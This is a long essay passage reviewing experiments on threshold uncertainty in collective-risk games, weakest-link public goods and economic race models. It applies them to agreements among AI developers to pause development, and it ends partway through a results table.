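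### When even the odds are unknown

Players in those experiments knew that every value in the range was equally likely. Economists call this risk, and use ambiguity for when the probabilities are unknown too. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) compared the two using a version of Milinski's game in which players who missed the threshold lost 90 percent of what they had left.

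The threshold was €120 for some groups. For others it was one of 13 values from €0 to €240, all equally likely. To create ambiguity for the rest, the experimenters sent one participant to another room to distribute 52 balls among the 13 values however they liked, without knowing what the balls were for. A ball drawn at the end determined the threshold. Nobody, including the experimenters, knew the odds during the game.

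In this game a disaster destroys only the money that players have kept, so the more they give, the less they have to lose. With 13 equally likely thresholds, the group does best on average by giving a total of €100, which gives it a 46 percent chance of meeting the threshold. Self-interested players would give much less. If five players give €20 each, the sixth ends up with an average of €20.60 by giving nothing, compared with €11.70 by giving €20. Dannenberg and colleagues find equilibria only at group totals of €0, €20 and €40.

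Uncertainty about the threshold generally lowered contributions and made them more erratic, especially under ambiguity, when groups didn't know the odds of each possible threshold. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011), an earlier working paper, reports how many groups' contributions would have met a threshold of €120. All ten groups that knew the threshold contributed enough, compared with two when all values were equally likely and none when a participant had set the odds by distributing balls. Yet groups in every version had initially proposed targets of about €120.

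The working paper suggests that ambiguity hurt groups through the way players reacted to each other. In the first round, groups facing ambiguity gave around €10, a little less than the usual amount of nearly €12. Players who were unsure how much the group needed then followed what the others had done. One group began with €6 and finished with €26, while another facing the same kind of ambiguity began with €14 and finished with €118. Groups that knew the threshold could recover from a slow start because they could see how much was still missing.

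Those are only correlations, like the link between early generosity and success in Tavoni's groups. The effect of ambiguity may also depend on the setting. *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* reports an experiment in which people shared a natural resource that could collapse. Groups that knew only that a threshold existed cooperated about as well as groups that knew its range. Announcing a range should make little difference if it is too wide to change anyone's incentives.

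### A gradual danger is the same game

Some dangers have no sharp threshold and may instead grow steadily more likely as a group does less to prevent them. Brown and Kroll (2017), in *Avoiding an uncertain catastrophe*, show that such a danger can create exactly the same game as a sharp but unknown threshold.

In one version of the experiment, six players with $40 each knew that giving a combined $120 would make them completely safe. Their chance of losing everything fell steadily from 100 percent if they gave nothing to zero if they gave $120. In another version, they were certain to lose everything if their total fell short of a threshold that was equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $120. A group that gave $60 had a 50 percent chance of losing everything in both versions, and the expected payoffs were also equal at every other total.

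The group does best by giving $120 in total, which leaves each player with $20. But if the other five give $20 each, a player who gives nothing has a five-sixths chance of keeping $40, worth $33 on average. Selfish players would give about $6 each, for a total of $36 and an expected payoff of $10.20 per player.

Brown and Kroll tested 378 students in 63 groups. Uncertainty lowered contributions compared with a known threshold and a fixed 50 percent risk, though contributions remained surprisingly high when the chance of loss varied with the total contributed. How the uncertainty was described mattered a great deal, even though the payoffs were the same. Unequal wealth did not necessarily reduce contributions, whereas Tavoni found that it did in groups that couldn't make pledges.

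If nobody can locate the threshold, each player faces the same incentives as if the danger had no threshold. A sharp threshold alone is therefore not enough to discourage free-riding.

### Warnings that narrow the range

Scientists may learn more about a threshold as a group approaches it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) studied whether this new information can rescue cooperation that began under wide uncertainty. The 240 participants played Dannenberg's game with dollars instead of euros. In two versions, players received an unexpected warning after the fifth round that the threshold lay in a narrower range.

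| What players knew about the threshold | Average total given | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The less precise warning did not clearly raise contributions or improve the odds of safety. Narrowing a range also rules out a very low threshold, so a group has to give more to keep the same chance of safety. The precise warning did raise contributions in the second half of the game. The improvement in the chance of safety, from 42 to 61 percent, could be due to luck, since there were only ten groups in each version.

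Even with the precise warning, most groups aimed for $120, the middle of the range, which left a 50 percent chance of disaster. Full safety required $132, or $2 more from each player, and only two groups in ten gave that much. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that selfish players who knew the narrower range would give a similar total, about $125, for a 70 percent chance of success.

These groups seem to have coped with wide uncertainty much better than those in the one-shot games, where the chance of success was almost zero. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty does less harm in a repeated game. But part of the difference comes from where the ranges begin. Barrett and Dannenberg's range started at 100 chips, so the 77 chips that groups gave could not reach the threshold. The range of $0 to $240 started at zero, so every dollar raised the chance of success. The two sets of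 groups gave nearly the same share of what full safety required, 39 and 42 percent.

A warning may also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) tested this on 750 people recruited online. They played in groups of five, with 40 tokens each and 25 groups in each version of the game. Some groups faced a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens for five rounds, then learned that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

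Both warnings made players give more in the second half, but usually not enough. Only 28 percent of groups with the less precise warning and 36 percent of those with the more precise one reached 150 tokens. Among groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start, 28 percent reached 150, so the warnings brought no clear improvement. Because the warnings came late, groups had little room for error. A group that had given 60 tokens by the halfway point needed to give 90 of the 100 it was still allowed.

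The warnings may have helped protect groups against the danger they had first expected. All the groups with the more precise warning gave at least 100 tokens, compared with 80 percent of those that faced a range of 50 to 150 throughout, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

The 2026 experiment also found that knowing the threshold is not always enough. Every group that knew the threshold was 100 tokens reached it, but only 64 percent did when they knew it was 150. Reaching the higher threshold takes more trust because it requires 30 of each player's 40 tokens. By the same calculation as for Milinski's game, a player should give that much only if they are at least 33 percent sure that all the others will, compared with 11 percent for the lower threshold.

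Contrary to most earlier work, one experiment found that groups that knew only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens gave no less than groups that knew it was 100. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the best total for a group facing this range was about 119 tokens, more than the 100 needed when the threshold was known. Players appear to have aimed for what was good for the group, although selfish ones would have stopped at about 66.

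Hurlstone and colleagues conclude from their two experiments and Barrett and Dannenberg's that a warning must be accurate to within roughly 10 percent of the threshold to work well. That figure is specific to these games, because the accuracy needed depends on what each player stands to lose and what each unit costs. With larger losses or cheaper contributions, a much less accurate warning could work.

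### Not knowing when the game will end

A group may know how much it must do but not how long it has. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues studied this problem in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020). Their 246 participants played Milinski's game with a 90 percent risk of loss.

Some groups knew that the game would last ten rounds. For others, it had a one-third chance of ending after the eighth round and after each later round. For the groups facing the most uncertainty, it had a one-fifth chance of ending after the sixth round and after each later round. The average length was ten rounds in every version.

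Timing uncertainty made players contribute earlier. Successful groups reached the target by about the eighth round with it, but only in the last round without it. Players also matched each other more closely, giving more after the others had been generous and less after they hadn't. But fewer players gave an equal share over the whole game, because more gave either a lot or very little.

About two-thirds of groups succeeded when they knew how long the game would last. Moderate uncertainty about the length made no significant difference, but high uncertainty seemed to lower the success rate. A group that planned to finish in the eighth round was safe under moderate uncertainty, but had a 36 percent chance of running out of time under high uncertainty.

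Uncertainty about timing harms incentives less than uncertainty about the threshold, because players still know the exact target. A player whose contribution takes the group to its target still makes everyone safe, and the group can remove the uncertainty by contributing early, without contributing any more in total. When the threshold itself is uncertain, a group can only be sure of reaching it by contributing enough to meet the highest possible threshold.

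### Why some games found the opposite

Uncertainty about a threshold can increase contributions if the public good is valuable enough, as McBride (2006) proved in *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty*. Suppose, for example, that five people each decide whether to pay 1 towards a project that succeeds if enough of them pay. If everyone knows that three payments are needed, and the project is worth more than 1 to each person, there is an equilibrium in which exactly three people pay, and a fourth payment would be wasted.

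If the project is equally likely to need two, three or four payments, the second, third and fourth payments each add a third to the chance of success. When the project is worth 4 to each person, each of those payments is worth 1.33 to the person making it. Four people, one more than before, can then be expected to pay if they trust each other to do so. When the project is worth 2, each payment is worth only 0.67, and nobody pays.

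When the range of possible thresholds is narrow compared with what each player has to lose, self-interest supports contributing enough to reach the top of the range, which is more than a known threshold in the middle would require. When the range is wide, self-interest supports contributing little or nothing. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, and which one applies depends on the value of the good, how much players give up by contributing, and the width of the range.

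Experiments suggest that uncertainty about the threshold can reduce or increase cooperation. A 2011 working paper by Dannenberg and colleagues reviews several of these studies. One of them, McBride's *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (2010), found that uncertainty reduced cooperation when the good had a relatively low value but could increase it when the value was higher. Kotani and colleagues found in 2010 that moderate uncertainty could help cooperation, while high uncertainty harmed it.

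The average height of the threshold may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Suleiman and colleagues found in 2001 that uncertainty helped when the average was high and hurt when it was low. This may be because a high known threshold discourages people, while an uncertain one lets them hope that less will be enough. In the 2026 experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, however, uncertainty did the most harm when the average was high. The share of groups reaching 150 tokens fell from 64 percent with a known threshold to 28 percent with a range of 100 to 200.

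The shape of the probability distribution also matters. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (Nitzan and Romano, 1990) showed that enough uncertainty always leads a group to provide too little, and that with some distributions even a tiny amount of uncertainty has this effect. A clear dividing line depends on all values in the range being equally likely. If the highest values are very unlikely, the last few units add almost no safety, and selfish players will stop before the top of even a narrow range.

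### What follows for agreements

Advocates of an agreement often try to persuade potential members that the danger is very great. In the ten-player example, this is essential if some players think a disaster would cost them less than their share of preventing it. Once everyone accepts that it would cost them more, further evidence about the damage may change little. With a threshold range of 100, players get back only a fifth of the cost of each unit of effort they contribute. Doubling the estimated loss would raise this to two-fifths, and free-riding would still be the dominant strategy.

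The example would reach the dividing line if the loss were five times as large, the range were one-fifth as wide, or contributions cost one-fifth as much. The loss cannot be made larger for members who already expect to lose everything in a disaster. In that case, research that narrows the range or cheaper ways of preventing the disaster can do more for cooperation than research that proves the danger is large. This is a reason to study which frontier AI capabilities and practices are dangerous, if the danger has a threshold that anyone can locate.

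Narrowing the range of possible thresholds may not help, however, if it remains too wide. Reducing the range from 100 to 50 would leave the players in a prisoner's dilemma, and Barrett and Dannenberg's groups still failed after their range had shrunk by four-fifths. Better information can also arrive too late to act on, or reveal that safety costs more than people expected. An agreement should therefore let its members revise their pledges when the evidence changes. In both of Hurlstone's experiments on warnings, groups made new pledges halfway through, and in the second experiment the new pledges predicted final contributions much better than the original ones. Members should also set their target near the top of the range, since aiming for the middle leaves an even chance of disaster when all values are equally likely.

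If the range stays too wide, the members have to deter each other from giving too little. In the example with a threshold between 50 and 150, a player who holds back one unit saves 1 and loses 0.20 in expected damage. A penalty of more than 0.80 for each missing unit would make it worthwhile to give a full share when the others do. A player who gives nothing would then face a total penalty of more than 12.

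Barrett and Dannenberg cite two treaties that turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game without anyone having to locate a threshold. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out. If losing that trade costs a country more than it gains by free-riding, it will want to join as long as enough others do. The MARPOL treaty reduced oil pollution by setting technical standards for tankers, which became more worthwhile for each country to adopt as more countries did.

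## How restraint in AI differs from contributing to a common fund

In most of the climate experiments, players pay into a single account, and each euro counts the same no matter who pays it. Whether the results apply to AI depends on what developers would be contributing to and whether their contributions would add up in the same way.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, look for public goods in AI comparable to a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. The absence of an AI disaster and knowledge of how to make AI safe fit better than AI systems themselves, which governments and companies can withhold from others. Developers would prevent a disaster by holding back and produce safety knowledge by doing research.

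### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, classified public goods by how individual contributions combine. Suppose three people contribute 2, 6 and 10. If the good depends on the sum, as with cuts in carbon emissions, they have 18 units of it. If it depends on the smallest contribution, they have only 2. This is a weakest-link good, like the dike around a low-lying island, which lets in the sea at its lowest section. If it depends on the largest, they have 10. Hirshleifer called this a best-shot good. An example is the search for a vaccine, where one success can protect everyone.

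Free-riding is least attractive with a weakest-link good. Someone who contributes less than the others lowers the amount that everyone gets, including themselves, and nobody else can make up the difference. With a best-shot good, everyone can wait for someone else to succeed. Hirshleifer showed that groups therefore underprovide weakest-link goods much less than ordinary public goods, and underprovide best-shot goods more. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this pattern in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989). Hirshleifer also used the weakest-link model to explain why people are often unselfish in a disaster, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty.

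### Why restraint is a weakest-link good

In both Milinski's game and Barrett's model of climate treaties, the outcome depends on the sum of the players' contributions. This suits climate change because, as Barrett notes, there is strong evidence that warming depends on cumulative emissions. A tonne that one country avoids emitting offsets a tonne that another country emits.

The world reaches a dangerous AI capability when the most advanced developer does, however far behind the others are. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a capability of 100, and three developers are at 90, 75 and 70. They are 10, 25 and 30 points from the danger, so the world is 10 points away. It would still be 10 points away if the two trailing developers stopped work. Restraint therefore works like a weakest-link good, because the developer closest to the danger sets the distance for everyone, while capability works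 like a best-shot good.

The trailing developers' restraint starts to matter when the leader stops, because one of them could then reach the dangerous level of capability instead. An agreement to pause has to include every developer that could reach that level while it lasts, so a longer pause needs more members. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts models with publicly downloadable weights 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. If the dangerous level were just ahead of the leader, a two-month pause might not need to include the developers of those models, but a two-year pause would.

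Restraint is sometimes only partly a weakest-link good. If each developer's systems carry a separate risk of disaster, every developer that holds back removes some of the danger, so the benefits of restraint partly add up. Developers also differ in how careful they are. One with poor safeguards might cause a disaster at a capability level that a more advanced rival handles safely, which would make it the weakest link even though its systems are less capable.

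### The number of developers

When safety requires everyone to hold back, each additional developer makes it less likely. Suppose each holds back with a probability of 90 percent, and they decide independently:

| Developers | Chance that all hold back | Probability each would need for a joint chance of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 98% |
| 10 | 35% | 99% |

If safety required only eight of the ten to hold back, the chance would be 93 percent. A common fund can likewise succeed when a few members give nothing, because generous members can make up the difference.

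Real decisions would not be fully independent. A serious accident or a new law might lead every developer to hold back at once, which would bring the chance that all of them do so closer to 90 percent. AI also has an advantage over climate change here, because few companies can build frontier systems, while nearly 200 countries emit greenhouse gases.

### Minimum-effort experiments

The best-known experiment on weakest-link goods is in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In each round, students chose a level of effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other, then learned the lowest level chosen in their group. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Players earned $1.30 each if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents each if everyone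 chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

This is a stag hunt with more hunters and more levels of effort. Everyone choosing the same level is an equilibrium, whichever level it is, and everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives these results:

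| Players | Cost of each unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 14 to 16 | 10 cents | 72% fell to the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| The same, with free effort | Nothing | 96% chose the highest effort by the fifth round |
| The same, after the cost returned | 10 cents | 84% fell to the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Pairs, with a new partner each round | 10 cents | No clear trend |
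| Pairs, with the same partner throughout | 10 cents | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |

The students understood the game, since nearly all of them chose the highest effort when it cost nothing, but they seem to have doubted each other. If the only choices were 7 and 1, a player should choose 7 when at least 50 percent sure that everyone else will. In a pair, that means being 50 percent sure of one person, while in a group of 15 it means being about 95 percent sure of each of the other 14.

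Pairs did well only if they stayed together, so size wasn't the only difference. A player with a permanent partner could choose high effort for a few rounds to encourage the partner to follow. AI developers also face the same rivals year after year, but there are more than two of them. *When and Why*, Devetag and Ortmann's survey of such experiments, reports that other researchers found the same collapse in groups as small as six.

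### What repairs coordination

Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. The early experiments left out much of what helps people coordinate in ordinary life. Groups coordinated better in later experiments when effort cost less, when players had more rounds with less at stake in each, and when they could tell each other what they planned to do. Large groups could also succeed if they started small and slowly admitted new members who knew the group's record, although this didn't work in every experiment. An AI agreement might likewise start with two or three leading developers.

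Some of these remedies suit AI better than others. Developers can talk to each other, but they can't count on having many low-stakes rounds to learn from their mistakes. In the minimum-effort game, a bad round costs a player about a dollar, and the next round starts fresh.

Several studies have looked for stronger remedies. Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, found that communication worked better when players gradually committed to the choices they announced than when their announcements were not binding. Deck and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, let players watch each other's choices in real time. Almost all groups reached the best equilibrium when players could see everyone, but seeing only their immediate neighbours in a circle didn't help. A developer that could observe its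 domestic rivals but not its foreign ones would resemble the players who saw only their neighbours.

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) analyses a theoretical remedy in which players bind themselves in advance to match the lowest contribution among the others. Nobody can then exploit a player who is willing to contribute the maximum. In AI, each developer would make a binding promise to pause for as long as every rival does, but this would protect a developer only if it could detect a breach in time to respond.

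Groups can also reward those who contribute more. Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, had groups of five create a fund worth ten times their lowest contribution. When the players shared the fund equally, contributions fell towards the minimum. When they saw what everyone had contributed and then decided the shares by majority vote, those who had given more received more. Contributions then stayed high, even though the groups changed after every game. Contributions also fell when players bargained without seeing each other's contributions. AI developers could try sharing profits from AI according to how well each had kept an agreement, but they would need a way to measure restraint, and the winner would still have to be willing to share.

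### Safety research adds up

Safety research is much closer to a common fund than restraint is. If one of ten equal contributors stops doing research, the others still produce nine-tenths of the total. But the restraint of nine developers may protect nobody if a tenth stops holding back. Research can also have a best-shot element, because one team might find a method that everyone can use.

Rival AI companies have good reasons to share safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that some safety advances give a company little competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. It says that every party benefits from agreeing on research priorities and sharing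 much of what researchers learn, with little or no competitive disadvantage.

Blomquist and colleagues are more cautious. Companies may free-ride on each other's safety research, although a great power or a leading company might gain enough to pay for much of it alone. A harder problem is that some safety research also makes AI more capable. Sharing it could help a rival race or spread abilities with military uses.

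Research also protects people only if developers apply it, and applying it is closer to a weakest-link good. The 2026 edition of the Consensus notes that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives to use them. Cooperating on research is therefore easier than joint restraint, but it cannot replace restraint if one careless developer can cause the disaster.

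### A prize for the defector

A country that free-rides on others' climate policies mainly saves the cost of cutting its own emissions, but an AI developer that breaks an agreement may also win the race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly contrasts an AI race, which may give the winner everything, with ordinary competition over productivity, in which firms keep roughly proportional positions.

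The essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that this difference is permanent. Overfishing and pollution begin as prisoner's dilemmas, but as the damage grows, defecting brings less benefit and cooperation becomes visibly worthwhile, so the game turns into a stag hunt. The essay gives three reasons why AI may not follow this path: using AI doesn't deplete anything, so a leader's advantage can keep growing; the race may have only one decisive round; and rivals cannot easily see a safety failure inside another developer's laboratory.

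The essay's claim about climate change is too strong, since decades of visible warming have not ended free-riding. Some of the damage from AI is also visible. The 2026 Consensus reports that safety incidents now affect millions of users, although these are far less severe than the catastrophe that would change the game. The essay also acknowledges a strong objection to its argument, which is that the game moves towards a stag hunt if developers come to believe that racing would make them lose control of what they build.

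*The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that states may prefer joint restraint if they decide before they know who would win. This could persuade them to sign an agreement, but they would have less reason to keep it after one of them has pulled ahead.

### Restraint that only buys time

The only lasting result of a pause in AI development is what people did with the extra time, but a climate agreement that collapses after ten years still leaves less carbon in the air than there would have been without it.

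Suppose the danger is again at 100, the leader is at 60 and its nearest rival is at 50, and both advance by 10 a year. The leader will reach the danger in four years. If only the leader slows to half speed, it will take eight years, but the rival will get there in five. The leader's restraint delays the danger by one year, which is the length of its lead. If both slow to half speed, the delay is four years.

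Those years are worth more if safety research is making progress. If it raises the dangerous level by 5 a year, developers at full speed still reach that level in eight years, but at half speed they never do. Partial restraint by everyone can therefore prevent a disaster if safety keeps up with capability, but otherwise only postpones it.

### Whether the climate evidence still applies

Success rates in climate games are a poor basis for predicting whether an AI agreement would succeed, because players in those games could make up for each other's shortfalls and none could win a race by giving less. But the most important finding, that uncertainty about a threshold undermines cooperation, might still hold for AI.

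In theory, a weakest-link good removes the incentive to free-ride that an uncertain threshold creates in a common fund. Take the earlier example, in which ten players each lose 20 if their total falls short of a threshold between 50 and 150. Now suppose that each player must separately reach a threshold between 5 and 15, and that all of them give 15. A player who gives 14 saves 1 but adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of 2. In the common fund, the same cut added only 1 percentage point, an expected loss of 0.20. Because giving less now leaves the player worse off, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game.

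People nevertheless did badly in a laboratory version of this game. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* compares a common fund with a weakest-link good in groups of ten. Each player had 20 tokens and lost €15 if the group failed. In the weakest-link groups, every player had to contribute a threshold number of tokens, while in the common-fund groups the total had to reach ten times that number. Players could make non-binding pledges before they contributed.

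| Threshold for each player | Average chance of success, weakest link | Average chance of success, common fund |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 60% |
| 14 to 16 tokens | 46% | 74% |
| 10 to 20 tokens | 15% | 50% |

Uncertainty hardly changed the average contribution in the weakest-link groups, but it led a few players to give very little. When the range of possible thresholds was widest, 5 percent of players gave nothing, and each caused their group to fail. Pledges also helped, as only 30 percent of weakest-link groups succeeded without them when the threshold was known.

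In the common fund, by contrast, uncertainty had no statistically significant effect, unlike in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. The players here mostly kept their pledges, which may explain the difference. The finding from the climate games is therefore less secure for common funds than those experiments suggested. It holds for weakest-link goods, but for a different reason, which is that a group cannot make up for its least cooperative member.

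A prize makes uncertainty even more harmful. Suppose it goes to whichever player gives least, and a disaster would destroy it. If everyone knows the threshold is 10 each, and everyone else gives 10, a player who gives 9 causes the disaster and gains nothing from the prize, however large it is. If the threshold could be anywhere from 5 to 15 each, and everyone else gives 15, a player who gives 14 has a 90 percent chance of keeping the prize. Although the player would lose 20 in a disaster, giving 14 is then worthwhile for any prize worth more than about 1.1. A known threshold can thus deter even a developer that badly wants to win, provided it expects the disaster to come before it could enjoy the victory.

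## Race models in which one disaster ruins every competitor

Tan, who works in finance, and the economists Fudenberg and Koh model races for a prize over time, but they disagree about whether a shared disaster can restrain rivals. Tan models the moment when a system is ready to deploy, while Fudenberg and Koh model the development before that.

### Why the size of the disaster drops out

In Tan's model, two players are each able to deploy an AGI worth *V*. Whoever deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. The AGI is safe with probability *s*, in which case the other player, the follower, gets a share *f* of its value and the leader keeps the rest. Otherwise a disaster costs each player *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

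- Leader: (1 − *f*)*sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *fsV* − (1 − *s*)*D*

The expected cost of the disaster, (1 − *s*)*D*, is the same for both. When a player subtracts one payoff from the other to see which role is better, that cost disappears. If the follower's share is less than half, leading is better once

*V* > *I*/[(1 − 2*f*)*s*].

Tan calls this value the preemption threshold. The disaster still affects whether deployment is worthwhile in itself, because the leader expects to come out ahead only if

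*V* > [*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*]/[(1 − *f*)*s*],

which is the survival threshold. Between the two lies what Tan calls the suicide region, where each player would rather deploy than follow, although it expects to lose by deploying.

Suppose the leader invests 1, the follower gets no benefit from the AGI, the AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe, and each player would lose 50 in a disaster. Leading is better than following if the AGI is worth more than 1.25, but the leader expects a net gain only if it is worth more than 13.75. If the AGI is worth 5, the leader expects to lose 7 and the follower expects to lose 10, so each player would rather deploy than let the other do it.

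| Cost of disaster to each player, *D* | Leading beats following above | Deployment pays for the leader above | Deployment pays for the two players together above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| 50 | 1.25 | 13.75 | 26.25 |
| 500 | 1.25 | 126.25 | 251.25 |

Tan correctly concludes that a larger disaster widens the suicide region, but this doesn't make anyone deploy sooner. The trigger stays at 1.25, and deploying at that point has a worse expected outcome. The last column includes both players' losses, so even a leader that waited until deploying was worthwhile for itself would deploy too early for the two players combined.

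The probability of disaster, unlike its cost, has some effect on the trigger. If the AGI were only 40 percent likely to be safe, the trigger would rise from 1.25 to 2.5, because the leader would be less likely to collect the prize.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a version of the argument for policymakers in which Washington and Beijing race because each regards certain defeat as worse than a high chance of catastrophe. The race in the original model does not depend on that preference. In the example, a follower gets zero if the AGI is safe, which is far better than a disaster, but it would still rather lead because following does not protect it from a disaster.

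Tan's two remedies, sharing the prize and making the leader liable, change terms that don't cancel. In the example, giving the follower about 48 percent of the prize would raise the trigger to 26.25, the best level for the two players together. Making the leader owe 100 if its AGI proved unsafe, twice one player's loss from the disaster, would have the same effect. Nobody could collect that debt after a global catastrophe, so Tan proposes that the leader deposit money in advance and lose it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate.

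On those terms, the deposit could be much smaller than Tan's formula implies. Under the formula, the leader has a 20 percent chance of losing 100, and a certain loss of 20 would have the same effect. Tan concedes that no company or state could post collateral large enough to match global ruin, but a partial deposit would still raise the trigger.

### The saviour premium

The harm from a disaster cancels out only if the disaster is equally likely whoever deploys. A player that thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's has another reason to go first. The added gain, which Tan calls the saviour premium, is *D* times the difference between the two probabilities of safety.

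With *D* at 50, a player that considers itself two percentage points safer than its rival gains 1 in this way, enough to cover its investment. It would deploy an AGI even if the only benefit was keeping its rival from deploying one. In this case a larger disaster does speed up the race. Both players can believe they are the safer one, although at most one can be right. Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

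Conversely, under the same formula, a player that thought its own AGI was 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 90 percent would wait until AGI was worth 7.5, because it would prefer the rival to go first. Credible evidence about each developer's safety could therefore slow the race if it corrected a developer's false belief that its own AGI was safer than its rival's.

### Whether the rival will deploy anyway

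Tan compares leading only with following, and assumes that if one player waits, its rival will deploy. If both players can wait indefinitely, it is also possible that neither deploys and each gets zero.

Take the example again, with an AGI worth 5, and assume that if both players try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first. One player's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
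|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −10 |
| Deploy | −7 | −8.5 |

This is an assurance game. A player that deploys while its rival waits loses 7 instead of getting zero, so joint waiting is an equilibrium, as is joint deployment. A player should wait if it is at least 18 percent confident that its rival will. This threshold now depends heavily on *D*, the harm from the disaster. It falls to 8 percent if *D* is 100 and rises to 60 percent if *D* is 20.

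Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. A state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as deterrence holds, so waiting has a payoff of about zero, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan argues that AGI is different because the loser could not retaliate. But waiting would be just as safe if the rival had its own reasons to prefer it.

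*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that the threat of preemption can leave a leader no better off than a follower, the condition that defines Tan's trigger. It also showed that if the gain from going first is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms adopt the technology late, and this is the best outcome that treats them alike.

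There is a good defense of Tan's conclusion if the value of AGI is certain to keep rising. Once it passes 13.75, deploying is worthwhile even against a rival that waits. Just before that point, a player will deploy because its expected loss from doing so is almost zero, while waiting means an expected loss of 10 when its rival deploys. The rival can foresee this and deploy slightly earlier, and the same reasoning repeats at lower and lower values until it reaches 1.25. Joint waiting therefore collapses if both players can foresee when someone will deploy, just as cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma collapses when the players know which round is the last.

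Better safety makes deployment worthwhile sooner, so it doesn't solve this problem. At 96 percent safety, deployment is worthwhile above about 3.1. The players would instead need to agree in advance on what happens at that point. If they committed to sharing the benefits equally, neither would gain by deploying first.

### When each firm can see the other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said he thought he would, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why firms with such preferences might still find it hard to stop.

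In this model, two firms improve their technology at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster may end both firms' profits forever while the capability frontier (the more advanced firm's capability) is rising. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

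This is equivalent to a disaster that strikes when the frontier crosses a threshold at an unknown level of capability. The danger in the model is a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Because a racing firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time, the hazard rate is also the chance of disaster per additional unit of capability.

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150, the hazard is zero below 50, 1 percent per unit just above 50, 2 percent at 100 and 10 percent at 140. It rises because each safe step narrows the range in which the threshold can still lie. A constant hazard represents a different kind of uncertainty, in which the next step is equally dangerous however many safe steps came before.

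A firm whose rival has already stopped faces a simple choice. Another step raises all its future profits by some percentage, but also risks losing them all. It should continue while the percentage gain exceeds the hazard, and stop when it no longer does. Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to find two limits on how far the frontier can go when each firm sees at once that the other has stopped:

- The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting line. The frontier always gets at least this far.
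- The upper limit is where two firms that are level with each other would each stop if it believed the other had just stopped. The frontier never goes further.

The race never goes past the upper limit. Suppose both firms reach that limit and one stops. The other sees that its rival is no longer moving, so it prefers to stop too. The first firm can predict this response, so it knows that if it stops, both will stop, which it prefers to racing on.

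One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples is a contest for market share. The market a firm can win grows by about 30 percent with each unit of its own technology, and the hazard starts at 20 percent per unit and rises as the frontier advances. Their formulas give these results:

| Effect of a lead on market share | Where the frontier stops | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the firms always share equally | 1.0 | 22% |
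| A firm one unit ahead gets 73% | Between 1.9 and 3.5 | 44% to 78% |

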